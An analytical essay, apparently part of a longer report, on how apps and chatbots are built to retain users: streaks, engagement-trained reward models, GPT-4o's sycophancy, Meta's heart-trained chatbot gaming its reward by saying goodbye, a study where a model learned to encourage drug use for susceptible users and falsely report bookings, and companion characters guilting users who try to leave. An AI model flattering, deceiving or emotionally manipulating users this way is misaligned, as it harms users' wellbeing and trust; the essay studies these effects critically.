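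Horne (2026), in *I replaced Duolingo with Gemini, and it’s (almost) the perfect alternative*, describes a long streak as "somewhere between an achievement and a hostage situation". Horne, who lives in Mexico and speaks intermediate Spanish, still found Duolingo useful for revision but felt it had taught as much as it could. For a week Horne tried a tutor built in Google's Gemini chatbot, which gave a short assessment and planned 12 lessons around the results. The tutor could adapt to Horne's weaknesses, but it couldn't test listening through spoken conversation, the skill Horne most needed to practise.

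Siddiqui (2026) makes a different complaint in *I love Duolingo, but its XP Boosts are driving me mad*. Siddiqui likes streaks and credits them with building a learning habit, but objects to what happens after a five-minute lesson at the end of a tiring day, when a treasure chest opens and triples all XP for the next ten minutes. The clock starts immediately, so the reward for finishing a lesson encourages the user to keep going. Siddiqui describes the result as anxiety.

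These users are not a typical sample, since two of them write about technology for a living. One lesson a day may be better than none, and Feinberg might have given up Spanish without the streak. But their accounts show that a learner can keep a streak going long after it has stopped helping them learn much.

### The best case for a streak

Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, defends the app's reminders by arguing that staying motivated is the hardest part of learning alone. He told Javed (2026), in the interview *Duolingo CEO Luis von Ahn on AI*, that people who want to learn a language often open Instagram or TikTok instead, and that reaching a good level takes hundreds or even thousands of hours.

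The strongest argument for progress mechanics is that they help people do things they want to do over a year but often don't feel like doing on a given evening. A streak gives them a small reason to practise that evening, much as arranging to meet a friend at the gym gives them a reason to exercise. If they come to regret relying on the streak, they can delete the app and lose only the streak count, while keeping the Spanish they have learned. A language app without such features would also have to compete for their attention with entertainment apps that use many techniques to hold it.

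The argument depends on the counter tracking what the user wants to achieve, not just time in the app. Suppose one learner does a five-minute lesson every day for a year, and another studies for an hour on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. At the end of the year, the first has a 365-day streak and about 30 hours of study, while the second has 156 hours and has never had a streak longer than one day. At the first learner's pace, 500 hours of study would take more than 16 years. The streak is a reasonable measure of regular practice, which matters in learning a language, but a poor measure of progress.

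Replika's level does worse on this test for someone who wants to become more confident with other people, because it counts messages to Replika. The test is harder to apply to someone who wants company, since time with the character may be the goal. A counter could track that time accurately while the habit takes time away from sleep or friends. A chosen goal is therefore a good reason to accept a streak, but the streak can still do harm.

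A company's goals also matter. Sriram (2026), in *Duolingo’s soft quarterly revenue outlook overshadows stronger user growth forecast*, reports that Duolingo is putting engagement ahead of short-term revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it set aside $11.4 million for a company-wide bonus that depends on growth in daily users. Von Ahn attributes that growth partly to better teaching, which is plausible, but staff would earn the same bonus if people came back only for their streaks. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, by contrast dropped its streaks because it worried that learners would lose motivation when something outside their control broke a streak.

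### ChatGPT's yearly award

Just before Christmas 2025, OpenAI released "Your Year with ChatGPT", a year-end summary modelled on Spotify Wrapped. It included the number of chats and messages, the user's busiest day, a poem, a pixel painting and predictions for 2026, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has a 2025 Year-End Summary Feature Like Spotify Wrapped*. Each user also got an award, such as "Creative Debugger" (eWeek, *OpenAI Debuts Personalized Year-in-Review ChatGPT Experience for Users*, 2025), and an "archetype" based on how they used ChatGPT.

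This is much milder than a daily streak. Users couldn't work towards an award they didn't know was coming, and nobody could lose one by missing a day. The summary didn't open automatically, according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*. But it required a minimum amount of activity and two memory settings, so people who had switched those settings off for privacy had to turn them on to take part. OpenAI probably benefited mainly from the publicity when people shared their results.

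In September 2026, OpenAI's help page still described only the 2025 edition, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October don't mention a new one. The first edition came out in late December, so a second could easily still follow. The release notes also list no streaks or badges for ordinary chats. The flashcards that ChatGPT gained in September, an obvious place for a streak, only let users mark what they know and practise the rest.

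Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gained a similar summary in July 2026. It shows the user's most active day, peak hour and number of conversations, and Anthropic's *See your monthly recap* describes no awards or streaks. A link beneath the activity chart lets users set break reminders and quiet hours. In Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*, Anthropic's Ryn Linthicum says the company wanted people to meet their goals more efficiently and hopefully "get off of Claude". But the summary also suggests new ways to use Claude, which could increase use as well as improve it. Google and Meta do not appear to have announced streaks or badges for Gemini or Meta AI.

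### Streaks and rankings at work

Since June 2026, programmers using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, have been able to type a command to see their current and best streaks (Nishimura, 2026, *Check token usage from the terminal with /usage*). The same screen shows their lifetime total of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and a grid that shades each day of the past year by how much they used the tool. Nishimura found that the streak gave a sense of "keeping it going".

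Employers can see these figures too. OpenAI's *Governance*, a guide for companies that use Codex, describes a table that ranks staff by measures including tokens and current streak. According to the guide, OpenAI doesn't report how many lines of code Codex writes because such a count can encourage the wrong behaviour. The same objection applies to ranking people by tokens or consecutive days of use.

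*A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes an unofficial leaderboard of Meta's 250 heaviest AI users, with titles such as "Token Legend". Some employees left AI agents running for hours to increase their totals. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. The employee who built the leaderboard took it down two days after the press reported on it. Meta also has an official dashboard, and OpenAI has a leaderboard for its own staff.

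Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon employees felt pressure to use AI tools as much as possible, even though the company had told them that token counts wouldn't affect their reviews. Even with no emotional attachment to the chatbot, an employee who thinks a manager is watching the ranking has much less choice than a companion app user, who can ignore the points or leave.

### Time spent and return visits

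In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It added that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. If OpenAI does not pursue longer conversations, it has one less reason to award points for chatting.

But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Duolingo's streak tests measured much the same thing. Return visits are better evidence of usefulness in a product without streaks, since nothing on the screen rewards the visit itself. But they look the same whether someone comes back every day for help with work or because they can't cope without the chatbot. A promise about time spent also doesn't settle how OpenAI should use people's approval in training. OpenAI acknowledged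 this problem in the same post, when it described an update that had made the model too agreeable.

OpenAI began showing break reminders in long sessions on the day it published the statement. In the post's example, users see a message that they have been chatting for a while, with the question "is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button clearly ends the conversation. OpenAI did not say how long a session had to last to trigger a reminder, or whether reminders led people to stop. Claude's quiet hours are closer to the best use of a streak because users choose in advance when to stop and the app reminds them of that choice, although they can dismiss the reminder.

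## XiaoIce, Chai and GPT-4o: training on what keeps or pleases users

Training can change every reply a chatbot gives, whereas break reminders and quiet hours leave its replies unchanged. A developer who trains a model on users' behaviour must first decide which behaviour counts as success. The makers of two companion chatbots, XiaoIce and Chai, chose long conversations, while OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval. These targets differ because a user may leave satisfied or stay to argue with a bad reply.

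### Turns per session

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 and gave it the personality of an 18-year-old girl. By July 2018 it ran on more than 40 platforms and had 660 million "active users", a figure that seems to count everyone who had subscribed. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft built it to form long-term emotional connections with users.

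XiaoIce's designers measured its success mainly by the average number of conversation-turns per session (CPS). A turn is one message from the user plus the chatbot's reply. XiaoIce averaged 23. Zhou and colleagues put the figure at 1 to 3 for digital assistants and, based on their own user study, at 9 for conversations between people.

Suppose people ask two chatbots how to word an apology to a friend. The first suggests a sentence, shortens it on request and accepts the user's thanks, which takes three turns. Its CPS, the average number of turns per session, is 3. The second asks how the quarrel began, describes a quarrel of its own and suggests the same sentence after 20 turns, so its CPS is 20. Some users may enjoy the longer conversation, and a lonely person may want it more than the apology, but CPS can't distinguish them from people who only wanted the wording.

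The metric also doesn't measure how often people return. Someone who chats ten times a week for three turns each time has a CPS of 3, while someone who chats once for 23 turns has a CPS of 23, even though the first person took more turns in total. Microsoft tracked the number of active users alongside CPS.

### How Microsoft raised the average

Zhou and colleagues describe chatting as a series of decisions in which the system receives a reward based on the user's response and aims to maximize expected CPS. In practice, the engineers wrote many of the rules by hand and used A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups of users, to help decide what to keep. CPS therefore shaped XiaoIce largely through its designers' choices.

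One component, the topic manager, detected when a conversation was stalling, for example when a user replied "OK" or "go on". It then picked a new subject based on the user's interests, what was popular and which suggestions users had accepted before. In a one-month test, it raised the average CPS of XiaoIce's general conversation by half a turn. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who said they were bored and going to bed, but then listened to a song and asked about concert tickets.

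The designers knew that a chatbot could inflate CPS by replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?" Most people would send another message, but few would want to talk to such a chatbot again. The designers therefore averaged CPS over one to six months. They also added skills such as weather reports and control of household devices. These skills shorten conversations, but the designers expected their usefulness to strengthen the user's bond with XiaoIce over time.

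Averaging over months protects against tricks that put people off, but the metric still rewards long conversations. A chatbot that settles everything in three turns still has a CPS of 3 after six months. The average can even rise if the people who have short conversations leave.

XiaoIce's CPS grew from 5 in its first version to 19 in its third and 23 in its fourth, where it stayed for the next two. Each version brought several new features and many new users, so the figures don't show which change mattered most. When Microsoft tested an emotion-recognition module on the social network Weibo, CPS barely changed, but active users there grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. The growth probably had other causes too, but it suggests that a feature can attract people without making them talk for longer.

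The longest conversation Zhou and colleagues report lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, with 7,151 turns. They limited sessions to 30 minutes to force users to take small breaks, "for the sake of the user's health". The company had evidently seen that some people would keep talking for much longer than was good for them.

### How Chai turned behaviour into a score

Chai Research automated much of what Microsoft's engineers had done by hand. Its app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company used people's behaviour in the app to choose its chatbots' replies.

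The Chai researchers further trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels and other literature, because training it on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot. For each reply, they knew how many more messages the user had sent and whether the user had pressed a button to get a different reply.

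The researchers took the labels from this record. In a conversation with six replies, they might label the first four 1, for engaging, and the last two 0, assuming that the final replies had made the user stop. No human had to judge what the replies said. A reply that left a tired user content to go to bed would get the same 0 as one that bored them.

Next, the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. Given the recent conversation and a possible reply, it estimated the probability that the label would be 1. They built it on GPT-2, a much smaller model than the chatbot.

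In the app, the chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest score. Suppose a user writes that they have finally finished an essay. The reward model might give "Well done" a score of 0.41, "You must be tired" 0.48, "What was it about?" 0.66 and "I knew you could do it! Can I read it?" 0.73. The user sees only the last. To the user, the chatbot now seems like a character that always wants to hear more, though choosing among its replies doesn't train it.

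Choosing from eight replies instead of four made conversations another 6.9% longer but doubled the cost of inference, so Chai stayed with four. Each tenfold increase in labelled replies also added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. A popular app can therefore get better at prolonging conversations because it has more of them to learn from.

### Longer conversations and returning users

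Irvine and colleagues tested three reward models on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared each with a chatbot that had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. The reward model that produced the longest conversations improved retention the least, while the one that avoided unsatisfactory replies hardly lengthened conversations but brought more people back. Irvine and colleagues don't explain the difference. A reply may prolong a conversation without giving the user a good reason to return the next month. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points each, so the gap between the first and second is reasonably clear,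 but the gap between the second and third could be chance.

The paper mainly claims that conversations became up to 70% longer. The largest gain it gives for a single test is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a better chatbot.

*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later Chai paper on combining smaller models, describes retention as a useful industry metric that may not match what the company really wants. It defines engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. Measuring engagement by time is a striking choice after the 2023 results, in which the longest conversations came with the smallest gain in retention.

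### How a thumbs-up helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained that it flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

In its brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, so the model drifted towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

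OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make the problem worse in some cases.

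Rewarding user approval can change a model's behavior even if the main reward signal stays the same. The numbers in this example are invented because OpenAI has not published its own. When a user asks about a poor business plan, a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply scores higher on the main signal alone, but the flattering reply scores higher overall if approval is given enough weight.

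| Weights | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 90% main signal, 10% approval | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 60% main signal, 40% approval | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The main signal scores the frank reply higher in both rows. In the second row, however, the flattering reply scores higher overall, so training would make flattery more common.

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update because the model gave irritating compliments and, more seriously, validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company linked these more serious behaviours to mental health risks and emotional over-reliance.

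Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The other test results looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new version, so the company released it. It later called this "the wrong call" and has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

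In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users in the A/B test preferred this version's replies and were also more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found it too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI attributes part of what went wrong in training to approval ratings, but return visits also counted in the version's favour when the company chose what to release. A company can therefore select for engagement without using it as a reward in training.

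The withdrawal did not solve the whole problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included the March version.

### Pressure in both directions

OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, arrived in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

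The company had reason to think users' preferences could help with that. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes the pressure on OpenAI that December. In passages quoted by ziyunli, people involved in training say that GPT-4o learned from comparisons in which users picked the better of two replies. ChatGPT showed users these comparisons millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning. In a passage reposted by Low (2025), someone who worked on the model calls the effect on daily users a "'wow' bump".

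In a memo that month, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. Tangermann reads this as a willingness to accept more sycophancy in return for engagement. The request could also have had other aims, since a thumbs-down often marks a real mistake and better use could mean filtering out flattery. Still, it shows that OpenAI remained willing to train on user approval after the April episode.

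When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Many of them protested, partly because its successor seemed cold and discouraged the relationships they had formed. Their approval of GPT-4o was presumably sincere, and a system trained on it would have brought the old personality back.

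### When approval ends the conversation

An experiment at Meta shows most clearly that users' approval of a chatbot and the time they spend with it can diverge. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same but varying the weight on hearts. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions.

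| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbots trained on hearts became more cheerful, and they also began to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts, and the most heavily trained one sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still writing. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Training on hearts therefore taught the models to say goodbye as well as to be cheerful. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the measure.

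Chai's reward model would have penalised the same behaviour, because it treated the last replies in a conversation as failures. Time spent is also a flawed measure, because a user may write more out of guilt or anger rather than enjoyment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) considers these explanations for why users keep writing after a chatbot responds to their goodbye.

The two targets are related, though. Han and colleagues at Meta chose hearts as a measure of approval partly because hearts predicted retention. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

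Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, so a small and probably unusual group of users shaped the model for everyone. Even the 28% gain amounts to just 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Han and colleagues write that they achieved this gain while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the helpfulness score dropped 16%, and safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. The version that gave hearts less weight makes a better case for the method.

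### Flattering the few

Average user approval may also hide what a model does to a minority of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The main experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. A language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, had it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

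In one setting, users described a temptation such as taking drugs and rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged them. In another, they asked for help with a booking when the booking tool was broken. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use in the first setting and claiming that bookings had succeeded in the second.

That result is unsurprising if every user rewards bad behaviour, so for the conversations about temptation the researchers made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning that they would reward a harmful reply. The rest preferred sensible advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart by how they described themselves. It gave harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

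An example with invented figures shows why. Two of 100 users are susceptible, and each user gives 0.8 points to the kind of reply they like and 0.2 to the other kind.

| Strategy | Points from 98 users | Points from 2 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 78.4 | 0.4 | 78.8 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 19.6 | 1.6 | 21.2 |
| A different reply for each group | 78.4 | 1.6 | 80.0 |

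Treating the groups differently scores highest, but only 1.5% higher than giving everyone sensible advice. A developer who looked only at the average score would see a small improvement and no sign of a problem.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this, with limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from training worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk people out of making one, which is harder to recognise as manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

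The experiment shows what this kind of training can do but doesn't measure how often it happens. The simulated users stated their weaknesses more plainly than most people would, the conversations lasted one or two turns, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. They did find similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also argue, reasonably, that the result matters even if only a small share of real users would reward harmful replies. These users may well include the people most attached to a chatbot.

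### Manipulation that nobody designed

GPT-4o could learn to flatter people without an instruction like the one someone at xAI wrote telling Ani to be jealous. If manipulative replies score well with some users and nothing else in training counts against them, a model will tend to produce more of them, even if its developer never wanted this.

This reasoning may not hold for every product. If a model never produces a manipulative reply during training, there is no manipulation to reinforce, although Williams and colleagues started with a model that behaved well almost everywhere, and manipulation appeared after only a few rounds of training. Another training signal may also outweigh the one that rewards keeping or pleasing users, as OpenAI's main signal apparently did before the April update. Finally, users may resent manipulation and leave, which would lower a score based on months of use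 but not one based on the next message.

Lack of intent is also a weaker excuse once the effect is known. OpenAI may not have foreseen how its ratings would interact with other changes, but any developer who adds a similar signal now knows what happened in April 2025. A developer who keeps the signal without checking for the same effect is at least partly choosing the result.

Evidence from real products is thinnest on harm. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length and retention, but not whether heavier users slept less, spent more or became distressed. Han and colleagues found that hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship, where attached users would be expected, but did not report how those users fared. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital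 and three died. Without a comparison group, these cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how much training on approval contributed.

There is also no public evidence that a commercial chatbot has learned to single out susceptible users. The tests companies describe would be poorly suited to finding this behavior because they mostly compare averages. To detect it, companies would need to check how a model treats the people who seem most dependent on it, which would mean looking closely at some very private conversations.

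## What companion chatbots say when a user tries to leave

Outsiders can rarely see how a company trained its chatbot, but they can say goodbye to it and read the reply. A goodbye is a good test because the user has just said they want to stop.

According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), between 11% and 20% of users, depending on the data, say goodbye before leaving a companion chatbot. On some apps, more than half do after longer conversations. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School points out that a goodbye also signals that the user is about to leave, which tempts a company that earns money from engagement to try to keep them there.

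### Goodbyes to six apps

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp collected six apps' replies to goodbyes, 200 from each app. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people read every reply and sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
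|---|---|---|
| Suggesting it is too soon to go | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to be hurt | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Offering a reason to stay | The character took a selfie today and asks if the user wants to see it | 16% |
| Holding the user back | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
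| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics at once.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, produced none. The study's main figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Tangermann's *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots* gives 43%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper.

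The most common tactic, a remark such as "You're leaving already?", is also one of the mildest, since many friends say this without manipulating anyone. Characters claimed to be hurt after about 8% of goodbyes to the five apps and described physically restraining the user after about 5%, which is strange after only four messages. Every conversation was new, so the audit can't show how a character treats someone it has talked to for a year.

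### How long people stayed

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people, leaving out the ignored goodbye. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. They then told the participants to send a farewell, and Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of the tactics, chosen at random. Participants could end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

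The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 adults each read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Wish to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Too soon to go | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim of hurt | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
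| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Holding back | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Reason to stay | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The paper reports that manipulative farewells increased the number of messages by up to 14 times, but from a very small baseline. People stayed about 80 seconds longer and sent three or four more messages.

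Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Users who leave for their own reasons might be harder to delay if they have somewhere to be, or easier if they are attached to the character.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

People who received the "one more thing" reply stayed mainly out of curiosity. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, but enjoyment was about 57 with or without it. The reply worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

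For all five tactics, anger helped explain why people wrote more messages, but not why they stayed longer. Angry people seem to have sent a quick complaint and left. After Jessie grabbed one person by the arm, the person asked, "Are you threatening me?" The evidence on anger is weaker than that on curiosity, because participants in the further experiment answered questions about curiosity and enjoyment but not about anger.

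Many participants were polite to the chatbot. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered courteously. One offered to return "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". They had all signed up to talk to an AI, so those who were polite to Jessie knew what it was. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology interviewed in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), says that very few users are unaware that they are talking to a chatbot, but they respond to it socially anyway.

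### Whether it pays

Replies in which the chatbot pleads with the user to stay or describes grabbing them seem to be bad for business. They raised participants' wish to quit by 24 and 28 points, respectively, and made them more inclined to warn others about the app. Participants also thought the company should be liable for such messages, and lawmakers have begun to address guilt-inducing replies.

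The "one more thing" reply kept people in the conversation longest and had no measurable effect on their wish to quit. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at noticing this tactic. Participants did notice it to some extent, since they rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply. According to a summary of the research on the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* page (2026), curiosity is less likely to keep people talking if they suspect manipulation. If so, the tactic should weaken once a user has stayed a few times for something that wasn't worth hearing.

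The experiment may understate how much the milder tactics hurt a company. It compared the manipulative replies with a neutral but curt one, "Okay. That's all for now", and people might have preferred a warm goodbye to either. Participants were also judging an app they had never used.

It is unclear how much a company gains from an extra minute and a half of conversation. The user may see another advert, but the company also pays for the extra replies. Chai's own tests give another reason for doubt, since the reward model that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest improvement in retention.

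### Leaving a partner

The participants in these experiments had known Jessie for at most 15 minutes, whereas twelve of Chen and Hiniker's 16 interviewees had been with their AI partner for over three months. Six interviewees had since ended the relationship.

Chen and Hiniker describe a kind of co-dependency, in which the companion claims to need the user and also promises to be there at any hour. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it or was only using him to meet some need. When a man wrote that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when he was busy or his life improved, and he ended up asking what was worrying it. Another woman feared she would go to college and die alone. Her companion told her she would meet people there, and added "you have me".

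Companions also ended message after message with a question, even when the conversation had reached a natural end. When one man was leaving for school, his companion said it wanted to hear all about his day that night.

Some people found it hard to leave for good. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam, when she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again several years later to find material for the study, the character said it had missed her. A man who meant to give up another app, Kindroid, kept returning because the characters waved and moved their mouths as they spoke. In the worst case, a Character.AI character that had become insulting and controlling threatened to kill itself when the user tried to break up with it. She knew the character wasn't real, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off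 another AI relationship.

Several interviewees felt responsible for their companion's feelings, but in the experiments guilt did not explain why participants stayed. These findings could both be right. De Freitas and his colleagues had expected guilt to matter little in a short chat with an unfamiliar chatbot, because people mostly feel guilt towards those they are close to. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how much "I need you" affects someone in a long relationship with a companion.

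The interviews can't show how much difference the pleading makes. Nobody knows whether the woman with the exam would have hesitated as long after a kind goodbye, and people with dramatic break-ups may have been more willing to take part. The experiments have a proper comparison but cover only the few minutes after a single goodbye. A company could combine the strengths of both by randomly giving long-standing users either a plain or a pleading farewell, then checking how long they stay, whether they come back and how they feel about it a month later. Giving the pleading version to people who are already dependent would be hard to justify, but a company whose characters already plead could switch the pleading off for randomly chosen users.

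### Affection for staying

These replies reward users without points or coins. If a user says goodnight and leaves, the last thing they read is that the character is hurt, but if they stay, the character is relieved and affectionate again. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which people repeat an action because it ends something unpleasant. The selfie is a more ordinary reward, which the user gets by staying.

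With a "one more thing" reply, as with a gacha draw, the user doesn't know what they will get and finds out within seconds. Shen, Hsee and Talloen argued that people take a small pleasure in finding out. But Jessie's users didn't report enjoying themselves more, so an uncertain reward may hold people's attention even when they get little pleasure from it.

Punishing users for saying goodbye is a flawed way to keep them in the app, because the character reacts only to the goodbye itself. Users who dislike the pleading may learn to close the app without saying goodbye.

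One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said that when she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her until she made it up to him. The arguments quickly used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to buy more. An argument that runs past the free limit earns the company money, whether or not anyone planned it.

### Design, training or the character's role

Characters might resist goodbyes because the company told them to, as xAI told Ani to be jealous. They might also have learned to do so in training, either because pleading kept earlier users talking or because the stories and chats that models learn from contain many drawn-out farewells. Or someone might have written the characters as clingy. De Freitas and his colleagues saw only the replies, so they do not settle on a cause.

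The researchers argue that the absence of these tactics in Flourish shows that a maker's aims matter. It does show that a chatbot can let users leave without them. But Flourish may also differ from the other apps in its model and characters, and begging a user to stay suits the role of a boyfriend better than that of a wellness coach. Chai's result is harder to explain if training is to blame. Chai published a method for choosing the replies that keep people talking, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. However, the researchers accessed Chai through an API, so the replies may not have gone through the same selection as those in the app.

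The roles chatbots play must explain some of this behaviour. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a jealous vampire will presumably react badly to a goodbye. The Character.AI boyfriend who threatened suicide was based on a mentally ill character from a novel. Another user had created him, and the user who was his girlfriend hadn't read the novel.

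Even in the same role, models can behave very differently. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models playing the same companions opposite simulated users who tried to provoke bad behaviour. The share of conversations in which the companion did something harmful ranged from 4% for the best model to 43% for the worst. The average rose from 10% after one turn to 28% after seven, so a short test would miss much of the problem. Forcibly stopping a user from leaving was only one of the 135 behaviours tested, so the overall rates give little information about how often it happened.

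Chatbots that aren't sold as companions can also sound needy. The man whose companion expressed worry about being dropped was using ChatGPT. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) quotes a customised version of Claude that describes itself as "possessive, protective, devoted". Its user says she did not set out to create a companion. A chatbot can evidently use possessive language without a companion app's hidden instructions, although a user's own instructions and months of romantic conversation could have the same effect as those instructions.

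A company could separate these causes fairly easily. It could send the same goodbyes to the same character before and after training on engagement, and a jump in pleading would suggest the training was a cause. To test for design, it could remove its instructions but keep the character's description. To test the role, it could rewrite a clingy character as an independent one. If the new version begged too, the description couldn't be the reason.

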